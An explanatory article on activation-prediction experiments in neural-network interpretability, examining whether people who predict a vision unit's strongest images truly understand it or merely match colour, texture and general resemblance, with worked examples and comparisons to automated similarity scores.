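# How people can predict a network unit's activations without understanding the unit

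## What is an activation-prediction task, and what is it meant to measure?

An activation-prediction task is a psychological experiment in which people try to predict how strongly one component of an artificial neural network will respond to an image. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such networks work internally, use it to find out whether a component makes sense to humans. The participant studies example images that produce a strong response in the component, then tries to pick which of two new images also produces one. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) introduced the version that later studies adopted and extended.

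### Units, activations and example images

Most of these experiments use convolutional neural networks, programs that turn an image into a guess about its content through a long series of layers. Each layer contains many channels. A channel applies one small filter at every position of its input and produces a grid of numbers, high wherever the local pattern fits the filter. To get one number per image, researchers average the grid. If $f_{ij}(x)$ is the channel's output at row $i$ and column $j$ for an image $x$, and the grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, then the activation is

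$$a(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x).$$

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) calls a channel averaged in this way a unit. The number alone doesn't show what in the image produced it, so somebody has to work that out by looking at pictures.

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and pick out those that activate the unit most, called its natural exemplars. They are easy to recognise, but things in photographs tend to occur together. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of dog eyes, which usually appear with dog faces. A row of dog portraits therefore doesn't show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face.

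Feature visualization is meant to get round this by making an image from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, describes the procedure. It starts from random noise, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would change the activation, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Without further constraints, the result is a mess of fine-grained patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. The method therefore adds constraints, such as penalising fine-grained noise or requiring the activation to stay high when the image shifts or rotates a little. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. That claim is open to doubt, because Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023)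 that a standard network processes feature visualizations along largely different internal paths from photographs.

*Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image gave a misleading first impression. The image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images at once and forced them to differ, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better guess. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon that was close enough to dog fur in texture and colour to activate the unit. Another unit responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies, so no single description would have covered it.

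### The standard trial

Borowski and colleagues built their experiment on Inception V1, a convolutional network from 2015 that was trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each trial concerns one unit. The left of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit very weakly, and the right shows nine that activate it very strongly. The centre shows two other photographs, the query images. The positive query activates the unit strongly and the negative query activates it weakly. The participant has to say which is the positive query.

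Each query image has the numbers 1 to 3 next to it, for "not confident", "somewhat confident" and "very confident". The participant clicks one number to record both their choice of image and their confidence. There is no time limit, but the computer records the response time. A green frame then appears around the correct image. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice because the participant must pick one of two options. Guessing gives 50% correct on average.

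People can do the task without knowing anything about neural networks. In a follow-up experiment, Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the strongly activating images were the "favorite images" of a "computer program" and asked which of the two photographs would be another favorite. Lay people and experts did about equally well. This could mean that people judge by how the images look, but it could also mean that the units' meaning is plain to everyone.

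In Experiment I, the main comparison, the researchers tested ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, on 45 units. They drew 36 units at random, one from each of the four branches in each of the network's nine main blocks, and picked the other nine by hand because they looked easy to interpret. Every participant judged every unit three times, once with natural exemplars as reference images, once with feature visualizations, and once with no reference images. The query images were always photographs and changed between conditions, so participants could not rely on remembering an earlier answer. The researchers also mixed in catch trials, in which one query image was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed only 2 of 180, so inattention explains little of the results.

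Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural exemplars (± 2 points, two standard errors) and 82% with feature visualizations (± 4). Without references, they performed close to chance. Natural exemplars also made them more confident and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included natural exemplars only as a baseline, and the result surprised them, especially because the feature visualizations activated the units roughly ten times as strongly.

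The condition without references shows that people could not pick the positive query just by choosing, say, the more striking photograph, so the reference images must have supplied something useful. They could have given people a correct idea of what activates the unit, or a general look to compare the two candidates against. The accuracy figure does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could because they wanted an upper bound on how much the example images help. They took the query images from the extremes of each unit's activations and showed nine reference images of each kind. This is a sensible way to test a visualization method, because people who cannot use it under the best conditions are unlikely to manage under worse ones. It is harder to generalize from a good score. The researchers warn that their result for feature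 visualizations may not hold for query images with less extreme activations.

### What it would mean to understand a unit

Experiment I compared two kinds of example image. Later work has used the same trial to measure the unit itself. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defines a neuron's human accuracy as the percentage of participants who select the correct image, and uses this percentage to check a computed index of interpretability. This requires the extra assumption that people who choose correctly have understood something about the neuron.

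To test whether success on an activation-prediction task shows that a person understands the unit, we need a definition of understanding that is separate from success on the task. One practical definition is being able to predict the unit's activation across its whole range, on unfamiliar images, and after someone alters an image.

The range of activations matters because a unit assigns a number to every possible image, and Zimmermann and colleagues point out that fully describing a mathematical function generally takes more than its extreme values. Borowski and colleagues raise a similar worry, that feature visualizations could miss a feature that produces only 70% of the maximum activation. Somebody who understands a unit should be able to rank two photographs from the middle of the range and recognise that neither activates the unit strongly.

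Unfamiliar images test whether a person's idea of the unit extends beyond the examples. In the spoon example, a person who thought the unit detected dogs would predict a weak response, while someone who thought it responded to a furry texture and colour might get it right.

Zimmermann and colleagues hold that a central part of causal understanding is predicting the effect of an intervention, such as whether the activation falls when a patch covers the dog's head. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, similarly distinguishes forward simulation, in which a person predicts a model's behaviour on a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which the person predicts its behaviour on a changed version of that input. The standard trial is an easy forward simulation, since the participant only has to say which of two very different activations is higher, without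 estimating either.

Not everyone would define understanding by prediction alone. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ask people to click on the part of a new image where a feature responds and, in a separate task, to describe the feature in words. Only the first task is a form of prediction. Colin and colleagues note that people may be able to locate a feature they cannot put into words, or name one they cannot locate. Their data are also evidence against relying on people's own sense of having understood. Participants felt more confident describing the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, than those of the other five models tested. Yet DINOv2 ranked last both on how well people located its features and on how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

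### Two participants with the same score

For example, a unit might respond to dogs' eyes. The nine strongly activating reference images are photographs of dogs, and the nine weakly activating ones show buildings, roads and fields. One query image is a portrait of a brown terrier, and the other shows a lorry on a motorway.

Ruth studies the references for a while. The dogs differ in colour and pose, and in one photograph most of the face is out of frame, but all of them show an eye. She concludes that the unit responds to eyes, finds two in the terrier portrait, and clicks 3. Paul sees that the pictures on the right are mostly brown and furry, as is the terrier, so he also clicks 3.

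The computer records two correct answers with full confidence. If the same thing happened on all 45 units, Ruth and Paul would finish with identical scores. Yet if they saw a close-up of a dog's back, with brown fur filling the frame and no eye visible, Paul would expect a strong activation and Ruth a weak one. They would also disagree if somebody covered the terrier's eyes, because the picture would still look much like the references.

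Paul is following his instructions correctly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) explain on the experiment's project page that participants are really being asked which central image is more similar to those on the right, and Paul answers that question. For some units, his method comes close to understanding. If a unit does respond to a furry texture in a certain colour, someone who matches texture and colour is using roughly the right property. But Paul's score does not show which units those are. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and that they did not know how the participants had done it.

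Four confounds can give Paul a high score:

- Strongly and weakly activating images often differ in low-level cues, meaning simple visual properties such as colour, texture, contrast or line orientation, and matching these can be enough to find the positive query.
- The query images come from the same extremes of activation as the reference images, so the positive query is likely to resemble the examples.
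- The trials can be so easy that people with a good grasp of the unit and people with a poor one score almost the same.
- The choice between two options allows a participant to rule out the negative query and take what is left, with no idea of what activates the unit.

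## How can matching colour and texture produce correct answers?

Paul relies on colours and textures, which often fill much of the picture and are easy to compare at a glance. Whether this is a mistake depends on the unit.

### When a cue is a confound

A low-level cue is a confound if it predicts the right answer in the trials but does not drive the unit, or only partly drives it. A cue drives a unit if adding or removing it changes the unit's activation while the rest of the image stays the same.

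By this definition, a colour that is equally common among strongly and weakly activating images isn't a confound, because it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A colour that fully accounts for the activation is the correct explanation of the unit, so it isn't a confound either.

Colour's influence on a unit is harder to spot when it is only partial. For example, a unit might have an activation of 8 when the image contains a dog's snout, plus another 2 when it contains brown fur. If most of the strongly activating photographs show brown dogs and the weakly activating ones show neither dogs nor brown fur, a participant who matches brown fur will nearly always choose correctly. But the same participant would expect the flank of a brown horse (activation 2) to activate the unit more than the face of a white poodle (activation 8).

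Someone who matches a texture can understand a unit better than someone who names an object. *Feature Visualization* compares photographs with optimised images for three units in one layer of Inception V1. The photographs suggest that the units respond to baseballs, animal faces and clouds, while the optimised images suggest stripes, snouts and fluffiness. If the first unit does respond to stripes, baseballs activate it because of their stripe-like stitching. A participant who thought it responded to baseballs would do well on photographs of baseballs but fail on a striped shirt, which someone who only matched stripes would get right. Stripes are only a plausible hypothesis, because there are doubts about how faithfully optimised images represent a unit.

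We therefore can't tell whether people understand a unit just from evidence that they use low-level cues. We also need to know what the unit responds to.

### An example with dogs and grass

Suppose a unit responds only to dog snouts. People often photograph dogs outdoors, so 90% of the photographs that activate the unit most contain grass, compared with 10% of those that activate it least. Paul judges by general appearance. On average, he will see grass in about eight of the nine pictures on the right of the screen and about one of the nine on the left. He decides to pick whichever query image contains grass, and to guess if both do or neither does.

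If the experimenter draws the two query images independently, there are four possible combinations:

| Positive query | Negative query | How often this happens | How often Paul is then right | Contribution to his score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | No grass | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 100% | 0.81 |
| Grass | Grass | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 50% | 0.045 |
| No grass | No grass | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 50% | 0.045 |
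| No grass | Grass | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0% | 0 |

The ties make up 0.18 of all trials and Paul gets half of them right, so he reaches an accuracy of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 without looking for any snouts.

More generally, if a share $p$ of the strongly activating images and a share $q$ of the weakly activating ones contain the cue, then the accuracy of someone who uses only that cue is

$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}.$$

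Someone who relies on a cue that appears in 60% of the strongly activating images and 20% of the weakly activating ones will answer correctly 70% of the time. The score depends only on the difference between those two percentages, so any cue that is more common in the strongly activating images will raise it above chance.

Combining cues can improve accuracy further. Suppose Paul notices that brown objects follow the same 90% and 10% pattern, and uses them to break ties over grass. If brown and grass occur independently of each other within each group of images, he gets 90% of the ties right, and his accuracy rises to 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.972. Neither cue affects the unit. Real cues overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a person who combines several of them could come close to a perfect score.

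These numbers are invented, so it means nothing that 90% is close to the 92% that participants achieved in Experiment I. Someone who knew that the unit responded to snouts but overlooked a few small ones might also score 90%. To tell this person apart from Paul, we would need trials where, for example, the positive query shows a dog on a sofa and the negative query shows an empty lawn. In this example, only 1% of trials have grass only in the negative query, so a participant who completed 45 trials would probably never see one.

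### What participants reported

Interviews provide some direct evidence that people in these experiments used simple visual cues. Borowski and colleagues interviewed the experts after Experiment I and the lay participants after the follow-up. People commonly mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations, small local structures and small objects. Most also said they had changed their strategy during the experiment.

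The researchers then looked at each of the 45 units in Experiment I to see what made some easier than others. Units that all ten participants got right with both natural exemplars and feature visualizations seemed to respond to a clear object part or to a shape, such as round as opposed to angular. Other fairly easy units, which eight to ten participants got right with both kinds of reference image, also had low-level cues such as colour or texture. Borowski and colleagues warn that ten answers per unit may be noisy. The difference between eight and ten correct answers could easily be luck. If people were right about a unit 90% of the time, all ten participants would choose correctly in about 35% of experiments, and eight or fewer would do so in about 26%.

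Two of the units show how hard it is to judge whether a cue is legitimate. One, from the first of the network's nine main blocks, seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. Eight of ten participants answered correctly with natural exemplars. If the researchers' description is correct, anyone who matched the direction of the stripes was using the same feature the unit responds to.

The other unit came from the third block, and nine of ten participants got it right with natural exemplars. The researchers thought its decisive feature was something very small, such as eyes or round, earth-coloured shapes. In one participant's trial with feature visualizations, the strongly activating references contained eyes and earthy colours, while the weakly activating ones contained eyes and limb-like structures. The positive query was a frog, which resembles both sets. A participant could have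 picked it for its colour, and it isn't clear whether that would have been a good reason.

Borowski and colleagues found that accuracy was fairly high throughout the network, though the first and last blocks seemed slightly harder than the rest. If people relied on low-level cues, we might expect them to do best on early layers, where units tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures. Borowski and colleagues also expected early layers to be easier when the references were feature visualizations. The result is only weak evidence against pure matching, because later units may respond to objects with distinctive colours and backgrounds.

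Zimmermann and colleagues show another easy unit, from the eighth of nine layers. In this experiment, participants compared two partly covered copies of one photograph. They describe the unit's feature as "presumably yellow-black", and it is fairly easy to identify in the reference images, although the images are diverse. The unit might respond to the colours themselves, in which case a person who looks for yellow and black has understood it. It might instead respond to something that is often yellow and black in photographs, such as the diagonal stripes on a safety barrier. Pictures alone can't rule out the second possibility, so "presumably" is appropriate.

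None of these observations shows how much of people's accuracy comes from low-level cues. Nobody changed the colour or texture of an image to see whether participants would change their answers. The interviews took place after the experiment and covered many units at once, so they don't link cues to particular choices. People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who remembers going by colour may also have noticed the shape, and someone who reports looking for dogs may have responded to brown fur. Even an accurate report of what a person looked at wouldn't show whether the unit responds to it.

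### Do image networks depend on texture and colour?

Research on whole networks gives a rough idea of how often matching colour or texture might lead to the correct answer. For several years the standard reference was a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labelled these images by texture more often than by shape, while people did the opposite. If networks mostly respond to texture, a participant who matches textures is using roughly the right cue.

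*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes this conclusion much less secure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out that the textures in the 2019 images also carried colours and bits of contour, and covered the background as well as the object. They also object to testing which of two conflicting cues a network follows. A network might follow a texture because it is conspicuous, without needing it to classify ordinary photographs. They therefore suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much classification accuracy remained.

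The researchers suppressed texture by smoothing the image with a filter that largely preserves edges. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid of squares and shuffling them, using a 3 × 3 grid for the overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for the shape of smaller parts. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its original accuracy with texture suppressed, 92% without colour and 83% with the overall shape disrupted, but only 28% with the shape of smaller parts disrupted. Human participants kept 76% in that last condition and at least 96% in the others.

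Shuffling the squares of the finer grid leaves the colours and fine textures within each square intact, so a person who matched only those would find the shuffled picture much like the original. ResNet-50, however, could no longer classify most of the shuffled images, which suggests that it depends heavily on contours and their arrangement over short distances. Of the cues that Borowski and colleagues' participants mentioned, edges and small local structures are the most similar to these features.

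Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, dispute this reading. Shuffling squares might simply do more damage to an image than smoothing it, in which case a larger drop in accuracy would not show that the network depends more on shape. To estimate the damage separately, they described each image with hand-designed measurements and combined these in the way that best separated 16 categories of object in the unaltered images. They then calculated

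$$J = \frac{\text{spread between categories}}{\text{spread within categories}}.$$

An alteration's damage is $1 - J_{\text{altered}}/J_{\text{clean}}$, which is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion that bends the image without creating artificial edges between squares. When they compared blurring and distortion at similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. They conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape.

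The correction is reasonable in principle, but the answer depends on how damage is measured. Blurring also removes fine contours, so it doesn't isolate texture completely. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds only for the alterations, networks and images they tested.

Both groups' results suggest that colour matters less than texture or local shape for networks that classify everyday photographs. In Jiang and colleagues' main comparison of single alterations, greyscale reduced all ten networks' accuracy less than blurring or distortion did. The convolutional networks kept 91% of their accuracy on average, and Inception V3, a later relative of the network in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, kept 90%. But Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on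 texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested shape against texture again with cleaner images, because even people often couldn't tell what the textures in the 2019 images were supposed to be. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, participants' answers about the textures scored 0.29 for the old images and 0.80 for the new ones. ResNet-50's preference for texture, where 0.5 means no preference, was 0.77 with the old images and 0.49 with the new images and a new scoring method. This result shows that the network can use both shape and texture, but not how often it uses each on ordinary photographs, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures.

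### From whole networks to single units

All of these experiments measure classification, which combines the activity of many units. A network that still recognises most objects in greyscale may contain many units that respond to colour, if other units can make up for their loss. The 92% that ResNet-50 kept without colour therefore doesn't measure how many of its units respond to colour.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies the network that Borowski and colleagues used. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that breaks a layer's activity down into features, only a few of which are active for any one image. In the sixth block, features for colour generally drew heavily on the branch with the smallest filters (1 × 1), while features for animal parts drew more evenly on the branch with 5 × 5 filters and the rest of the layer.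 Nine of the 45 units in Experiment I came from 1 × 1 branches. The colour features show that colour still matters halfway through the network, but they don't prove that any single channel responds to colour, because each feature combines several channels.

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares images by how similarly a network represents them. In the early layers of every model, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared a low-level category with it, such as degree of texture. The models differed in their late layers. In DINOv2 and in iGPT, a model that learns to predict images pixel by pixel, the neighbours of one example image all had outdoor backgrounds, mostly green grass of similar texture. In ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the neighbours included logs and wooden floorboards. Paul's attention to grass might therefore be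 partly justified for some units in DINOv2, but less so in ConvNeXt.

*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) takes a more direct approach by testing each unit in CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. Its Color Selectivity Index compares a unit's responses to colour and greyscale versions of the 100 image patches that activate it most. A large difference means that the unit's response depends on colour. Because a greyscale patch keeps its texture, a small difference does not show that only shape matters, although the paper interprets it that way.

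Borowski and colleagues did not measure colour selectivity for their 45 units, so we can only roughly guess how many respond to low-level cues such as colour or texture. They tested five units from each of the nine blocks, so if only units in the first two blocks responded to such cues, there would be at most ten. The number could be higher, because the units that may respond to stripes and fluffiness are in the third block, the colour features are in the sixth, and the yellow-black unit is in the eighth. But it is unlikely to include most of the later units, many of which seem to respond to parts of objects. For those units, a participant who matched colour or texture could still have chosen correctly while being wrong about what they respond to.

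## Can a similarity measure that knows nothing about the unit do as well as people?

A program can carry out Paul's method by comparing each query image with the reference images and picking the query that looks more like the strongly activating ones. It needs neither access to the network nor a description of what the unit responds to. If it gets as many trials right as people do, people could have got their scores without understanding the unit.

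Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), built such a program and called its result the Machine Interpretability Score. They wanted to replace the human experiments with something cheaper, not to discredit them. An earlier team had spent at least $12,000 on having people judge just 767 units.

### How the Machine Interpretability Score works

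The program receives the same images as a participant: nine references that activate the unit strongly ($E^+$), nine that activate it weakly ($E^-$), the positive query $q^+$ and the negative query $q^-$.

To measure how alike two images are, Zimmermann and colleagues use DreamSim, a perceptual similarity measure that its designers fitted to human judgments of which pictures look alike. DreamSim passes an image through several pretrained vision networks, which turn it into a long list of numbers. The similarity $f$ of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 1 if the lists point in the same direction.

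The program then averages a query's similarity to the nine images in a set, and subtracts one average from the other to find out which set the query resembles more:

$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E} f(q,e), \qquad \Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-).$$

If the program had to choose, it would pick the query with the larger $\Delta$. Zimmermann and colleagues instead convert the gap between the two values into a probability of choosing correctly:

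$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different query images.

The constant $\alpha$ determines how quickly the probability rises with the gap. The researchers chose it using human scores for a random 5% of the units, so that the program's scores would cover roughly the same range as people's. They give its value as 0.16 and print it as a multiplier, as above, but this can't be quite right. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 4 and no unit could score above 0.65, yet the paper reports average scores of 0.99 for some groups of units. The value makes sense if the program divides the gap by 0.16.

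Suppose that in the trial with the terrier and the lorry, the terrier's average similarity is 0.55 to the dogs and 0.20 to the buildings, roads and fields, so its $\Delta$ is 0.35. The lorry's averages are 0.25 and 0.40, so its $\Delta$ is −0.15. The gap is 0.50. Dividing by 0.16 gives 3.125, and $p$ is 0.96. The result also depends on the lorry, because a terrier that resembled both sets equally would still have the higher $\Delta$ if the lorry looked enough like the roads.

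The score can differ from the percentage of trials that the program gets right. If the gap were 0.2 on all 20 trials, the program would choose correctly every time, but the unit would score only 0.78. And because the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to human scores, similar averages for people and the program don't show that the two are equally accurate. Checking whether the same units are easy for both is more informative, since $\alpha$ has little effect on how the units rank.

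### How well the program predicts people's scores

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the program with an existing dataset in which about 30 people had judged each unit. The correlation between people's scores and the program's was 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 when the scores were averaged over each network's units, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

The correlation for individual units is about as high as it could be, because the measured scores are noisy. If people choose correctly for a unit 80% of the time, the score from a sample of 30 answers will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. The researchers simulated this noise and estimated that even a perfect prediction of each unit's true difficulty would have a correlation of only 0.82 with the measured scores.

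They also repeated the comparison with two older similarity measures. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) runs both images through AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet, and adds up the weighted differences between its outputs at several layers. DISTS works similarly with another early network, VGG16, and compares structure and texture.

| Similarity measure | Correlation across networks | Correlation across units |
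|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

All three measures reproduce people's ranking of the networks almost perfectly, so matching that ranking is weak evidence of how people judge a particular unit. The measures differ much more in their results for individual units. DreamSim may do best because it is sensitive to what the pictures show, while LPIPS depends more on local patterns and where they are. DreamSim could also be a less noisy measure of the same kind of resemblance.

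In a follow-up experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues made their predictions before collecting any answers. For Inception V1 (which they call GoogLeNet) and ResNet-50, they scored all the untested units and selected the 42 highest and 42 lowest. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in Inception V1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then recruited 236 people online to do the usual task. People did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest, with randomly chosen units in between. This order is better evidence than the correlation of 0.85 in the new data, because a high correlation is easier to get when the units come only from the two extremes.

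The experiment shows that similarity predicts people's success, but not that similarity causes it. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the experiment as a causal intervention, but they varied which units people saw, not how similar a given unit's query images were to the references.

### Can resemblance alone give the right answers?

The Machine Interpretability Score doesn't measure how often the program would be right if it had to choose between the two queries. A year earlier, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, David Klindt and colleagues had tested an even simpler program that did choose. It ignored the weakly activating references and picked the query that was more similar to its closest match among the nine strongly activating ones.

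Klindt and colleagues report that the program's accuracy was "often at ceiling", meaning so close to 100% that it hardly distinguished one unit from another. This was part of the reason they decided against using accuracy as their measure of interpretability. "Often" doesn't specify how many units were at ceiling, but this result is still the most direct evidence that someone could do very well on these trials just by finding the closest match.

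They also tried a program that compared only the average colour of the images. They used an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures, to see whether certain combinations of neurons were easier to interpret than single neurons. Every program did better on the combinations, but the colour program's score rose the most. Much of the improvement may come from images that share a colour, but a researcher who saw only the improved scores might conclude that the combinations stood for clearer concepts.

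Units can be predictable even in a network that has learned nothing. Zimmermann and colleagues computed scores for a ResNet-50 before training, when its filters were still random, and the average was already above chance. Its units seemed to depend heavily on colour, judging by the images that activated them most. Matching colours might be roughly the right way to predict such a unit, but the unit doesn't represent anything in particular. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as training continued. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

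A different task allows a direct comparison between people and a program. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, showed participants three groups of ten image patches. Two groups came from the patches that most activated one neuron, and the third came from another neuron. Participants identified the odd group 85.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A program that summarised each group with a general-purpose vision model, and took the two most similar groups as the pair, was right more than 97% of the time.

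Dreyer and colleagues offered a bonus for high accuracy and excluded anyone who scored below 55%, but they point out that people who do online studies for money often hurry, so the remaining participants may still not have done their best. The task also differs from activation prediction, because participants compared whole groups of images and were told to look for an outlier. But the right answer depended on which neuron the images came from, and the program could find that answer without any information about either neuron.

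The same project produced measures that correlated above 0.74 with human judgments. These results are less relevant here because the judgments were mostly opinions about the example images, and someone can see a common theme in those images and still be wrong about the neuron. For instance, the measure of clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of a neuron's example images, and the researchers compared it with participants' ratings of how easy it was to see a common theme.

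We also can't assume that one automatic measure will do as well as another. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) evaluated features that sparse autoencoders extracted from vision models. The established measures of interpretability didn't correlate with each other or with a score that the researchers adapted from work on language models and checked in a user study.

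### What follows if the program succeeds?

A program that chooses by resemblance works without any hypothesis about what the unit responds to. If it can score as well as people, a high score doesn't require such a hypothesis, regardless of how people actually choose.

The similarity program's high score is a problem for the test because we know the program gets it without working out what the unit responds to. Another program might work out that a unit responds to eyes, search both query images for eyes, and also score highly. That wouldn't count against the test, because the program would have done what the test is supposed to measure.

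The correlation between units doesn't justify concluding that people also choose by resemblance. For example, one unit might respond to dogs' eyes and another to an odd mixture of bicycles, lace and sunsets. The first unit's images look alike, so Paul and the program will score higher on it. Ruth will too, because she can more easily notice what the images have in common. Her scores would rise and fall with the program's even if she never compared the general look of two pictures.

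Some of the networks inside DreamSim learned from images paired with text, as CLIP did, so DreamSim can treat a black poodle and a brown terrier as similar because both are dogs. It might even register that both pictures show eyes. So DreamSim's success doesn't show that people could have managed with colour and texture alone. LPIPS is closer to a test of low-level cues, and it predicts people's scores for individual units much less well. But LPIPS uses AlexNet, which also learned to recognise objects, so it isn't a pure measure of colour and texture either.

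Another complication is that AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, as were many of the networks that these experiments test. Networks trained on the same photographs may develop similar units, so the program might contain a feature close to the unit being tested, although it has no way to identify which one. Even without information about the unit, its measure of similarity may therefore be closer to the network's than a person's would be.

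These doubts affect how we should interpret the largest application of the score. Zimmermann and colleagues used it on more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that better ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. They conclude that more accurate models are less interpretable. A safer conclusion is that a unit's most and least activating images are harder to tell apart by appearance in more accurate models. The researchers also warn that if people start designing models to get high scores, the models could do well on the measure but remain obscure to humans.

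A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, could work more like Ruth does, by describing what a unit responds to and then using the description to choose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest replacing the similarity measure with such a model because it might provide a description as well as a score.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a related experiment on 643 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. For each neuron, the researchers gave Gemini 3.0 Pro, Google's vision-language model, the 15 images that activated the neuron most and the 15 that activated it least. Gemini wrote a short hypothesis about the neuron and turned it into instructions for an image generator. The researchers then used a computer model of the neuron to predict its response to the generated images. For more than 96% of the neurons, the generated images produced a stronger predicted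 response than 95% of natural images. Randomly chosen photographs reached this level for only 10% of the neurons.

This is stricter than matching photographs in one respect, because any resemblance the description doesn't mention is lost. If Gemini wrote "dog snout", the grass in the original photographs wouldn't automatically carry over, though an image generator asked for a dog may well add grass anyway. The experiment also didn't ask Gemini to choose between two query images, so we can't compare its results with people's scores on the standard trial.

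### What could a comparison of individual trials add?

Two participants can have the same score and make different mistakes. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 trials right and the program gets 90 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, we should expect both to be right on 72 trials and both to be wrong on 2, so they would make the same choice on 74. With the same scores, they would make the same choice on 90 if the person was wrong on every trial that the program got wrong.

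A statistic called Cohen's kappa separates the two cases by comparing the observed agreement with what we would expect from unrelated mistakes:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

$\kappa$ is 0 in the first case and (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.62, in the second. A high value would suggest that the same pictures mislead both people and the program.

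Klindt and colleagues compared their LPIPS program with people's choices on individual queries, using units from four parts of ResNet-50. They report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the program favours the left image more strongly in a trial where the participant chose the left image than in one where the participant chose the right. An AUC of 0.5 means the program's similarities don't help predict people's choices, and 1 means they always put the two trials in the correct order.

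The AUC reached 0.71 at best, and the program predicted people's choices better in the two earlier parts of the network than in the two later ones. This fits the idea that people match simple patterns in early layers and use something else, such as the identity of objects, in later ones. But LPIPS might also miss the kinds of resemblance that people notice in later layers. Even 0.71 may overstate how similarly people and the program choose, because both usually pick the positive query and so will often agree just because they are both right.

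The odd-one-out experiment provides some evidence that a program can do better than people even when different trials are difficult for each. Dreyer and colleagues tried to identify the trials on which fewer than 65% of participants found the outlier. The computed similarity between the outlier and the other two groups identified these trials less accurately than participants' own ratings of similarity and confidence did.

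Researchers could test whether people rely on resemblance in activation prediction by comparing trials for the same unit, which would control for some units being easier for everybody. If people match images, they should make more mistakes when the gap between $\Delta(q^+)$ and $\Delta(q^-)$ is small, and they should usually be wrong when it is negative. If they have worked out what the unit responds to, they should do well whenever the feature is visible, whatever the gap.

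The trials that the program gets wrong are the most useful. If most people get them right, they must be using information that the similarity measure lacks. That could be knowledge of the unit or a kind of resemblance that the measure doesn't capture, so researchers would need to try several measures. Existing answers might be enough for a first attempt, but researchers would have to combine results from many units, because each unit has about 30 answers spread over as many as 20 trials, which may leave only one or two per trial.

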